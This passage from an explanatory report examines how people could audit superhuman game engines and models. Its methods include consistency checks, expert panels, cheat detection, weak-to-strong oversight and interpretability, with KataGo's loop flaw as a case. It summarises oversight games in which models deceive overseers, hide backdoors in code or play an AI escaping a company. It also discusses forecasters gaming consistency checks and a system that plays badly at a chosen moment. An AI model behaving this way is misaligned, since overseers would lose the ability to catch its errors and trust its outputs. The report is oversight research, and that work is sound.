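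The test should also include a predictor that takes less computation, such as whether the engine changes its move when it searches twice as long. If that predictor finds the same mistakes, checking rotations adds little. The main difficulty is the number of positions required. At the 0.028% error rate that Haque and colleagues measured in a five-piece endgame with 1,600 simulations, finding 400 mistakes would take about 1.4 million positions, each evaluated eight times.

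### How the checks fail

The most serious weakness of these tests is that they miss errors the system repeats in every version of the question. The same network usually evaluates both boards in a pair, so it tends to make the same mistake on both. Developers can also build the symmetry into the program, for example by turning every board so that the player to move sits at the bottom. The engine would then pass the mirroring rule almost automatically, however good or bad its evaluations were. Comparing two engines helps only if their errors differ, which an auditor can't assume for Stockfish and Leela.

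An auditor can look for shared errors by mixing in some questions with known answers. If the system gets many of them wrong without contradicting itself, the check is missing errors of that kind.

Consistency rules that hold only approximately cause false alarms. In 223 of the 500 pairs of positions that Hu and colleagues used, rotating the board removed castling rights. They kept only pairs that Stockfish evaluated almost equally, which limits the problem but makes the test depend on Stockfish. Rewording a question can also change its meaning slightly, and a forecast that people act on can change the outcome it predicts.

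Such flaws matter more as systems improve. If 2% of the pairs are not really equivalent and the system truly contradicts itself on 0.1%, up to 95% of the contradictions flagged could be false. The remedy is to check a random sample of pairs by hand. Yuan and colleagues reviewed 50 groups for each of their three types of rule and found no mistakes, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8% per type.

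The third failure comes from training a system to pass the checks. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question never contradicts itself about an event and its opposite or about a reworded question, but its forecasts are useless. In a less extreme case, Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the check on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove the profit a trader could make from their inconsistencies. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

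The usual way to guard against a forecaster simply learning to pass its consistency checks is to keep some of them out of training. Suppose developers train a forecaster to be consistent on opposite and reworded questions, and testers then also check its conditional probabilities for contradictions. If contradictions fall by 80% on opposites and rewordings but don't change on conditional probabilities, the forecaster has probably learned to pass the checks it was trained on, and its scores on those checks are no longer good evidence about its other forecasts.

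## Asking human experts to judge moves they could not find

An engine can pass every consistency check and still be wrong, so an auditor might also ask strong players to judge its moves. The players are weaker than the engine, but judging a move can be easier than finding it, just as checking a crossword answer is easier than thinking of one. How much easier depends on whether the judge must decide at once from the position alone, first sees how play continues, or has help from other people or programs.

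### Move 37 and move 78

In the second game of the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. Go players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalled in an interview that players were so shocked they suspected the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made an error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes Silver and also includes an account from Marc Lanctot, who was watching in DeepMind's London office. His colleague Lucas Baker, who was explaining the game to the room, stopped talking and then tried to work out the reason for the move. People there were unsure where the game was going for the next hour or two. On the official English broadcast, the professional Michael Redmond found the move strange,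 and his co-host thought it was a mistake.

The experts could not tell at first whether AlphaGo's move 37 was very good or very bad. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver calls the move brilliant, but AlphaGo won four of the five games and might well have won this one with an ordinary move. Move 37 is also a selected example, because people printed T-shirts about it after it turned out well and tend to forget surprising moves that turned out slightly worse than the usual ones. To know how well an expert's surprise indicates the quality of a move, we would need a list of all the moves that surprised the experts, with a correct verdict on each.

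Two games later, Lee made the surprising move. He was behind when he pushed a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre at move 78, and he went on to win. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79. Its value network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning then, and the estimate collapsed only around move 87. An overseer who relied on that estimate would have been warned eight moves late, after the damage was done. Hassabis's account also implies that AlphaGo could have kept its lead with a better reply to Lee's move.

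### The judge's own error rate

Before trusting a panel of experts, an auditor should know how often they are wrong. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) measured this in chess by using tablebases to find players' mistakes in positions with six or fewer pieces from real games. The study covered 24.6 million moves from online amateur games, many played with three minutes per side, and 880,000 from international tournaments.

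The best predictor of a mistake was the share of legal moves that were mistakes, which they call the blunder potential, β. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any particular good move as any particular bad one. The expected error rate is then

β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The formula roughly fits the data with c = 15 for the amateurs and c = 100 for the tournament players.

| Share of legal moves that are mistakes | Amateurs, expected error rate | Tournament players, expected error rate |
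|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Among the amateurs, a 600-point rating advantage did not make up for a 20-percentage-point increase in the share of available moves that were bad. In a few common positions, the stronger players made more mistakes than the weaker ones. So a panel's rating is a poor guide to how reliable it is on a particular kind of position, and the auditor has to measure that directly.

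The error rates also show why, when an expert and an engine disagree, the expert is usually wrong. In the five-piece endgame that Haque and colleagues audited, Leela with 1,600 simulations made about 28 mistakes per 100,000 moves. An expert who wrongly condemns 1% of good moves would raise about 1,000 false alarms over the same number of moves, so even if the expert caught all 28 mistakes, fewer than 3% of the flags would be real. The flags are still useful if the auditor can check them easily, for example by letting another engine search those positions for an hour.

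Judging a move is a different task from choosing one, and could be easier. Anderson and colleagues also ran a quiz for visitors to two chess forums, and 720 people took part. Each question showed two positions from real games, with the players' ratings and remaining time, and asked in which one White had blundered. The visitors were right 69% of the time. A simple statistical model was right 79% of the time, mostly by picking the position with the higher blunder potential, but it had an advantage because that number was calculated from the tablebase. The quiz tested people's sense of where a player is likely to blunder more than their ability to recognise a bad move.

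### A controlled test with engine moves

There seems to be no published experiment in which players try to tell a superhuman engine's good moves from its mistakes. Audits of small endgames supply the known mistakes that such a test needs. Leela with 400 simulations made 665 mistakes in three of the endgames that Haque and colleagues examined (pawn against pawn, pawn against rook, and queen against rook).

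1. Take 600 of the mistakes and pair each with a correct Leela move from the same endgame and a position with a similar blunder potential. Without this matching, a judge could score well by always picking the more dangerous position, as the statistical model did.
2. Recruit 30 titled players and give each of them 60 pairs. They judge 20 pairs in 30 seconds each without help, 20 after seeing the next ten moves that Leela expects, and 20 with the help of another engine that has no tablebases.
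3. Arrange the pairs so that three different players see each one, each under a different condition. This gives 600 answers per condition on the same 600 pairs.
4. Set the pass mark at 85% correct. Guessing would score 50%.

Answers from one player tend to be similar, so 600 answers may give only as much information as 300 independent ones. The margin of error at 85% accuracy would then be about four points, so a panel that passes probably has a true accuracy above 80%. Each player should also judge some single moves, most of them correct, because pairs give no estimate of the false-alarm rate.

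A panel that misjudges moves with four pieces on the board would be hard to trust in a middlegame with 25. Passing the four-piece test would be weaker evidence about the panel's reliability, because titled players study four-piece endgames from books and have no such theory for most of the positions where engines are hardest to follow.

### After seeing the continuation

Showing the judge how play continues helps most when the line is forced. If an engine gives up a queen and every reply leads to mate in four moves, an amateur can verify it. Most lines are less clear. In *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, Barthelemy (2025) measured the number of reasonable alternatives along the sequence of best moves. Lines with many alternatives were hard for most players below expert level, especially when the engine's evaluation was within one pawn of equal, as it was in about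 two thirds of the positions. The engine may give the same +0.5 to a position where good moves are easy to find and to one where White must find six difficult moves in a row.

People tend to be impressed by a move that looks wrong at first and right later. *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) found that users of the chess site Lichess are less likely to find a move brilliant if a weak engine rates it as highly as a strong one does. This is a problem for a judge because a strong engine's real mistake can also look wrong to a weak player at first, and only the continuation can distinguish it from a good move. But the engine also chooses the continuation. When Stockfish misjudged the fortress against Leela, the line it expected would have ended with White far ahead in material, and a judge who saw only that line would have agreed with Stockfish.

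Judges can instead try to play on from the engine's move themselves. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, note that players often adopt an engine's suggestion and then can't follow it up. They propose counting a move as understandable if a weaker player can take over afterwards and still do well. To test this, they paired a strong program with a weak one and flipped a coin before every move to decide which would choose it. The weak program was a version of the neural network Maia trained to play like people rated around 1100.

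A program that looked one move ahead for each side and allowed for its partner's weaknesses scored 66% in these team games against a team led by a small version of Leela, but only about 14% when it played the same Leela alone. Another program scored 60% in a variant where the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak one chooses the move, but 0.5% alone. So an overseer who accepts only moves that a person can follow up would have to give up a lot of strength. No human players took part, and people may differ from Maia, the program that stood in for them.

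### Catching cheats

Chess officials face a version of the recognition problem because cheaters mix a few superhuman moves in with their own. Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules, according to *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026).

The simplest statistical test counts how often a player chooses the engine's top move. This is misleading in easy positions, where even weak players often find the best move. Kenneth Regan and his co-workers therefore model how likely a player of a given strength is to find each move, taking the position's difficulty into account, and look for players who do much better than predicted. Networks like Maia offer a similar baseline by predicting what a person of a given level would play.

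Commentators often call a move an engine move because of its style. In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) had 24 players each play eight five-minute games against four kinds of opponent, including a person and a weakened Stockfish. The participants often called the weakened Stockfish's moves strange. Stockfish plays below its full strength by adding random amounts to the scores of inferior moves, which produces mistakes that people rarely make. Eisma and colleagues conclude that where computers are superhuman, passing for human depends on making human-like mistakes. A player who notices odd errors will catch a badly disguised engine but miss a person who consults an engine only twice.

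Keren measured how much such rare help improves results. Two copies of Stockfish, both set to a rating of 1500, played each other, and a helper rated 3190 could replace a few of White's moves. One version of the helper replaced a move when its own choice improved White's expected score by more than a fixed threshold. Another estimated how much replacing a move now would add to the final result and compared this with the expected gain from waiting. Each score below is an average over a million games.

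| Help for White | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move chosen at random | 0.512 |
| Five moves chosen at random | 0.585 |
| One move, fixed threshold | 0.656 |
| One move, compared with waiting | 0.705 |
| Two moves, compared with waiting | 0.822 |
| Up to four moves, fixed thresholds | 0.907 |

People would gain less than the engines, because they are worse at winning from a good position. When White's expected score was 0.75 after 30 moves, the engines went on to score 0.81, while Lichess players of about the same rating scored 0.64. Correcting for this, Keren estimates that one well-chosen move would give a human cheat an average score of 0.63, but this is rough because no people played in the experiment.

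Counting matches with the engine's first choice would take a long time to catch this cheat. Suppose a player normally matches it on 45% of 30 moves, or 13.5 times a game, with a standard deviation of 2.7. One assisted move per game raises that average by at most 0.55. Officials who screen thousands of players need a strict threshold, and at four standard errors they would need about 390 games, or about 100 if the player had two assisted moves per game. Methods like Regan's do better because they give more weight to moves that a player of that strength would hardly ever find.

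An overseer has the reverse task of finding a few bad moves by a very strong player. Bad moves made at random will often do little harm, but a system that chose one moment per game to play badly could do a lot of harm while barely changing its error count. Keren's table also suggests that an overseer who can correct only a few decisions should choose them carefully. However, the helper in these games was a superhuman engine that could estimate how much each move mattered. A human overseer would often pick the wrong moment, so the gain would be somewhere between that from random corrections and that from well-chosen ones.

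### Advisers who may be lying

A judge who can't evaluate a move alone can ask others, but some of them may have a reason to mislead. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reports the first of a series of informal games of this kind. A human player with three human advisers, including Zane, faced the program Komodo 12. One adviser was honest and two were trying to make the player lose. Another person assigned the roles at random and told the advisers privately, so the player had to decide whom to believe from their arguments about the moves.

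The player is in a similar position to someone who depends on AI systems that know more and may not all be trustworthy. A single game isn't enough to measure how well people cope, because the player might have lost to Komodo anyway. The experiment needs two comparison groups, one with no advisers and one with only honest advisers. If the player won 10% of games alone and 30% with a mix of honest and dishonest advisers, detecting the difference reliably would take about 50 games in each group.

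How much a game's result shows also depends on the opponent's strength. Losing to a much weaker opponent shows that the lies did real damage, while beating one proves little. Against a much stronger opponent, a win is the informative result and a loss proves little. The dishonest advisers in *Deception Chess* were also people, so a player who resisted them would not necessarily resist an engine that can recommend a losing move whose flaw appears only 20 moves later. And if one good move at the right moment is worth as much as Keren found, a dishonest adviser may need to persuade the player only once per game.

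### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Researchers can run many more trials if a weak AI model replaces the human judge. In 2023 OpenAI tried this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training strong language models on answers from weaker ones. One task was to find the best move in chess puzzles. OpenAI measured how much of the gap between the two models' scores the strong one recovered. For example, if the weak model solves 30% of puzzles, and the strong model solves 70% after training on correct answers but 40% after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered a quarter of the gap. On the chess puzzles, the share was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and could pass 40% when the two models were similar in size. The largest model in the study was GPT-4, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

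Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the gap in ability between an overseer and the model it oversees. They set up games between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, a model that tries to get past it. Language models of different strengths played both roles, and the researchers calculated a separate rating for each role from the results. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Arena ratings use the same scale as chess ratings but are not comparable with them.

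- In Mafia, five villagers try to find the one player who is secretly killing them.
- In Debate, the Houdinis are the two debaters and the Guard is the judge.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a company, and a third model decides what happens.

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards improved with capability, while Houdinis improved more slowly or not at all. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from capability than Guards did because stronger models more often wrote a hidden fault that worked, though their working faults were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

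The researchers then calculated the chance of success if a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose that Guard and Houdini are evenly matched when their general ratings are equal, and that ability helps both equally. A Guard 400 points weaker then succeeds 9% of the time. If an intermediate model splits the gap into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time and both succeed only 6% of the time, so the intermediate model makes things worse. If the game favours the Guard by 400 points, covering the same gap in one step succeeds 50% of the time, in two steps 58% and in three steps 56%.

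With the best number of steps, the estimated success rate at a gap of 400 points was 13.5% in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate rate is only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing. All four rates fall at larger gaps.

These estimates are extrapolations, because the models listed in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a summary of the work by its lead researchers, have ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue and that the steps are independent, although when one overseer misses a flaw, the next may miss it too. The Houdinis were following instructions to deceive, and Engels and colleagues expect that models trained to deceive would be a more realistic test. The qualitative result should carry over best, which is that whether oversight works across a large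 gap depends heavily on the task, and people can design some tasks to favour the overseer.

### Whether the judges get better

Human experts' judgment can change, and Go players have had ten years to learn from programs that beat them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021 with the choices of a superhuman program. Professionals made significantly better moves after such programs appeared. They also played new moves more often for a given position, and these new moves were better than earlier ones. Silver gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, which rediscovered the standard human corner sequences during its training and then replaced some of them with its own. Professionals now study the program's sequences.

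Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, find that professionals accepted positions with more tension after 2016 than before, and came close to the level of a strong engine. Their measure of tension is high when one move can affect many parts of the board at once. To calculate it, they use KataGo to estimate who will end up owning each point, add stones at random points, and record which groups and contested areas change together.

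The rise began after 2008, though, when the best Go programs were improving quickly but were still well below professional level, so superhuman programs can't explain all of it. Tension also doesn't measure skill. Beginners have more of it than masters because they leave scattered fights unsettled. In balanced positions, the professionals' error rate still climbed steadily through the late middlegame, while the engines' rate stayed low. People's ability to handle complicated positions seems to have improved more slowly than their ability to enter them.

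Playing better moves should make someone a better judge. More direct teaching may also help, such as the lessons in which grandmasters studied concepts that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero. But both Go studies use a strong program to rate moves, so a professional who memorises its openings will score higher even without understanding them. A professional who trains with KataGo every day may also learn its mistakes along with its strengths. That would make them less useful for oversight, because a judge is most useful when their errors differ from the engine's.

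An auditor could check whether training with KataGo makes human judges share its mistakes by using endgames that have exact solutions, including the long corridors where Husna and Müller found that KataGo makes mistakes. Two panels of equal strength, one that trains with KataGo and one that mostly doesn't, would judge the same moves, half of them KataGo's errors. If the first panel approves 60% of the errors and the second 45%, training with the engine has made the judges more like the system they are supposed to check.

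## Looking inside game-playing networks for knowledge and flaws

A panel of experts sees only an engine's moves, but a researcher with a copy of the engine can also read every number its neural network computes to choose them. Interpretability is the work of figuring out what those numbers mean. It could help people oversee a network that plays better than they do, by letting them learn what it has learned and find its flaws before an opponent does. Chess provides some evidence that people can learn from a network this way. Finding flaws is harder, and in the best-known case, a flaw in KataGo, an opponent found it first.

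### Why board games suit this work

A network passes a position through a series of layers, and the numbers each layer produces are its activations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied a network with 20 layers in its main part. Each layer produces 256 grids, called channels, with one number for each of the 64 squares, so it has 16,384 activations, none of them labelled.

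A short program can label any chess position by whether a player is in check or how many pawns each side has, so researchers can test a claim that certain activations represent check on as many positions as they like. They can also alter one detail of a position, such as the colour of a single Go stone, and see which activations change. A claim that some activations in a language model represent honesty is much harder to test, because people would first have to agree on which sentences are honest.

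### Probes

A probe is a simple formula that predicts a human concept from the activations of one layer. McGrath and colleagues built probes for the parts of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, such as king safety and mobility, and for 116 concepts that they programmed themselves. The procedure was the same for each concept:

1. Calculate the concept's value in up to 100,000 positions from human games, and record the network's activations in the same positions.
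2. Find the weighted sum of activations that best predicts the concept, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The penalty keeps the probe simple, so that it reads information from the network instead of working out the concept by itself.
3. Score the probe on 30,000 other positions.
4. Repeat this for every layer and for versions of the network saved during training.
5. Compare the scores with those of probes that read the raw board, a network with random weights, or random labels.

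For concepts with a range of values, the score is

r² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an r² of 0. If Stockfish's evaluations have a standard deviation of two pawns, a probe with an r² of 0.75 has a typical error of one pawn.

The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score from about the tenth layer onwards, after 64,000 of the network's million training steps. Most concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 steps and then improved quickly. A second training run gave similar results. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it can't have copied these concepts from people.

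One probe predicted whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Its accuracy rose through the layers, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without search.

Some of the probes' errors also came from a real difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe rated White more highly than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's search plays out exchanges before it evaluates a position, so its evaluation formula can ignore a pending capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

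A low score is harder to interpret. Probes for some pawn concepts failed at every layer, but the network may store that information in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. The penalty also makes it hard to detect a concept spread over many squares.

A probe may also fail because the researcher is looking for the wrong concept. Simple probes did badly at reading disc colour from a network trained on records of Othello games. In 2023 Neel Nanda found that they worked well when used to tell whether a disc belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white.

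Probe results also depend on the layer examined. Probes for threats and for the difference in material did best in an early layer of the trained network and much worse in later ones. The network may use this information and then discard it, so a researcher who examined only the last layer would wrongly conclude that the network does not calculate threats.

### Changing the activations

A probe can also succeed when the network doesn't use the concept. The probe may be detecting something that usually occurs with the concept, or information that has no effect on the move. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it inside the network and see whether the output changes.

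Changing the board is a poor way to test how a single concept affects a network's choice of move, because it usually changes several concepts at once. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that can't move without exposing its own king to check. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so if the network then chooses a different move, either change could be the reason.

Researchers can instead change the activations directly. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, represent a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. In an experiment described in their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they shifted AlphaZero's activations slightly in the direction of a strategic concept and gave it 100 puzzles on that theme. AlphaZero solved more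 of them than before, and the gain was largest for the concepts whose weights had been most accurate on new positions. This is evidence that these concepts affect AlphaZero's choice of moves.

The main risk in changing a network's activations is creating a pattern that no real position would produce. The network may then behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the concept. Activation patching reduces this risk by copying activations from another real position.

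Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used patching in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* to test whether Leela's network plans ahead without search. They took chess puzzles, altered each position slightly so that the solution no longer worked, and copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. Suppose the network gives the right move a 70% probability. If copying one square's activations lowers this to 20% and copying any other square's leaves it near 70%, the network's choice depends on information stored at that first square.

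In many puzzles, one of the most important squares was the one the player would move to after the opponent's reply. A separate probe predicted this later move with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line. Because the puzzles were selected, the result shows that the network can look ahead but not how often it does so in ordinary games.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They used probes to read the network's planned routes for the boxes, and they could make it follow a different plan by changing its activations.

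### Sparse dictionaries

Probes and interventions like these start from a concept that a person has already named. A sparse dictionary, usually a small network called a sparse autoencoder, can be trained without naming any concepts first. It learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then look at the positions that activate each feature and try to work out what it represents. They can't easily tell whether the dictionary has found the right features.

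In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on small language models that had learned chess or Othello from written records of games. For each fact about the board, such as a white knight on f3, they looked for the dictionary feature that detected it best.

Suppose a knight is on f3 in 1,000 positions, and a feature is active in 900 positions, including 810 of those 1,000. The feature is right in 90% of the positions where it is active, and it detects 81% of the knights on f3. The usual combined score, F1, is 2 × 0.9 × 0.81 / (0.9 + 0.81), or 0.85. The dictionary's overall score is the average of each fact's best F1 score. A second test is to reconstruct the whole board from the features that reliably detect a fact.

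The dictionaries did far better on trained models than on untrained ones, but worse than probes that had been given the correct labels, so they missed some of the information in the activations. No such labels exist for a language model's concepts of people or plans, so a researcher could not tell how much a dictionary had missed there. Even in chess, the labels cover where the pieces are but not the strategic ideas that make a network superhuman.

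### Finding concepts that people may lack

Schut and colleagues wanted to find what AlphaZero had learned about chess that people had not. They developed a method for finding such concepts without naming them first:

1. Find positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves. The right choice in these positions probably depends on something that AlphaZero learned late in training.
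2. In each position, take the line of play that the search preferred and several lines that it rejected.
3. Find a list of weights, with as many zeros as possible, that gives the positions in the preferred line a higher concept score than the matching positions in the rejected lines. If the plan avoids something, look for a lower score instead.
4. Keep the concept only if a weaker network can learn it from examples.
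5. Keep it only if it appears to be new.

In step 3, a layer with three activations might have the values (4, 1, 2) after the preferred move and (1, 3, 2) after a rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) are a possible concept because they score the preferred move higher, 4 to 1. The weights (0, 1, 0) are not, because they score it lower, 1 to 3. Many possible concepts fit a single pair, but each further comparison along the lines of play rules out more of them.

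In step 4, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. The researchers trained it on the final version's choices in other positions with the same concept, and compared it with a student that had trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Step 5 removed 27.1% of the rest, which would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

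The test for novelty is indirect. A concept passes if its weights are easier to rebuild from the activations that AlphaZero's games produce than from those that human games produce. It can therefore pass because people rarely get the chance to use it, even if grandmasters understand it well. The concepts are also hard to put into words. Schut and colleagues describe one roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but say that a short label would oversimplify it.

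### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues turned the concepts into puzzles and gave them to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first solved the puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. The preprint reports the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

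| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

The overall score rose from 25% to 46%. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 3 to 39 percentage points. Nearly half the extra correct answers came from the first grandmaster. Without that player, the score rose from 13 of 40 to 19 of 40, which could easily be luck. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle.

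In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves its bishop to g5, where Black can chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero's detour gets Black to move the pawn to h6, which weakens the defences around Black's king and makes a queen sacrifice possible later. The grandmaster failed all four of the initial puzzles for this concept and solved two of the four new ones.

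Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one, because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, the rook was badly placed there.

Besides being small, the study had no comparison group. Scores may have risen because the new puzzles were easier, or because the grandmasters became better at guessing AlphaZero's moves in general. Schut and colleagues controlled for general improvement in the experiment with the student network, but not in the one with people. If studying random AlphaZero positions would raise the score from 25% to 35%, and studying the concepts raises it to 46%, detecting that difference reliably would take about 300 answers per group, six times as many as the four grandmasters gave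 after studying.

Second, a grandmaster's answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's own move, so learning one of AlphaZero's mistakes would have looked like improvement. For oversight, it would be better to check answers against a long search by an engine of a different type or, when few enough pieces remain, a tablebase. The study is still evidence that experts can learn to predict a stronger system's choices from examples selected using its internals, which is a useful first step towards checking those choices.

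### The flaw in KataGo

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. The adversarial policy that beats KataGo gets it to build a large group that forms a closed loop, then surrounds and captures the group while KataGo still predicts that it will win.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, whose researchers trained this adversary, looks in KataGo's activations for the cause of the flaw. It compares pairs of positions that are almost identical, except that the loop is complete in one and broken in the other. Changing the colour of one or two stones, or moving one stone by a single point, breaks the loop but leaves the score nearly unchanged and does not affect which groups survive or which move is best. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions in some of these pairs very differently. A consistency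 check finds contradictions of this kind, so anyone who had thought of testing loops could have discovered the flaw without an adversary.

The activations for the two positions were fairly similar up to layer 25. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the original network with a later version that had trained on loop positions. Those channels showed nothing unusual in a control pair where the loop was broken in both positions.

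This is a useful clue but not an explanation. It rests on three pairs of positions and one control pair. The later version of the network also began to differ from the original several layers earlier, especially from about layer 21, so the channels in layer 26 may result from the error rather than cause it. A researcher could test this with patching, by copying those channels from the broken-loop position into the complete-loop one. If KataGo then judged the group correctly, the error would have to pass through them.

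David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggests that information about liberties travels round the loop from stone to stone, and the network doesn't detect when it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and evaluate the group as safe. A probe could test this too. If it gave accurate liberty counts for ordinary groups but gave 12 for a loop with only four, that would support Wu's hypothesis.

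Wu based the repair on the adversary's games, not on KataGo's activations. He picked positions from those games by hand and added similar groups with different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's training games then started from such positions. The original adversary won none of 400 games against a later network that used search. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 search visits per move, again by capturing loops of stones.

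This also shows why a change in activations is weak evidence that a repair has worked. Training on the new positions changed the channels in layer 26 in much the same way as breaking the loop did, which could have been mistaken for a successful repair. The retrained adversary attacked a larger KataGo network than the one whose activations the researchers had studied, but both networks had trained on the same new positions.

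Ordinary probing would probably not have found the flaw first. Suppose a probe predicts whether a group will survive and is right in 98% of ordinary positions, and that loops occur in one position in 10,000. If the probe were wrong about every loop, its overall accuracy would fall only to 97.99%. A researcher would need a reason to suspect loops and test them separately. An adversary is rewarded for winning, so it finds such positions even if no one has thought of them. Interpretability seems more useful afterwards, for working out how far a known flaw extends.

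### Decisions that come from the search

An engine's move depends on its search as well as its network. McGrath and colleagues studied only AlphaZero's network, so their results describe how it assesses a position before any search. Schut and colleagues took their concepts from lines of play that the search had preferred, so their results cover more of how the engine chooses a move.

Search removed nearly all of Leela's mistakes in the small endgames that Haque and colleagues audited, so a researcher who explained the mistakes of the network alone would mostly be explaining mistakes that the engine doesn't make in play.

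Search can also introduce a mistake, as it did when Leela abandoned a winning move in a five-piece endgame. Someone who examined only the activations for that endgame's starting position would miss the mistake.

In Plaskett's puzzle, Leela's policy and its position values both misled the search. The policy steered the search towards the wrong move, and Maharaj and colleagues found that when the search ended, Leela still rated the winning move as leaving White 5.6 pawns behind, almost a pawn worse than its first choice. The winning line gives up material and shows no benefit until checkmate, so the values the search collected along the way also favoured the wrong move.

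Before looking inside a network for the cause of a mistake, a researcher should compare the move the policy prefers with the move the engine plays after searching. If only the policy's move is wrong, the search already corrects the error. If both are wrong, the researcher should start with the policy, though the value estimates may be wrong as well. If the policy is right and the search overrules it, the researcher should check the value estimates for the positions the search reached. For KataGo's weakness with loops of stones, the researcher should examine the network, because the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

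## How far AlphaFold's confidence scores can be trusted

KataGo's estimate of a game's result is a measure of its confidence, but it did not reveal the program's flaw with loops of stones. AlphaFold reports its confidence in much more detail, and biologists use the scores to decide which parts of a predicted protein structure they can rely on.

A wrong prediction does not count against AlphaFold's confidence score if the score was low. The auditor wants to know whether the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system is 80% confident in each of 1,000 answers, about 800 of them are right.

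### The score for each amino acid

AlphaFold gives each residue (an amino acid in the protein chain) a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT, or predicted local distance difference test. The score estimates how closely the predicted structure around that residue would match an experimental one.

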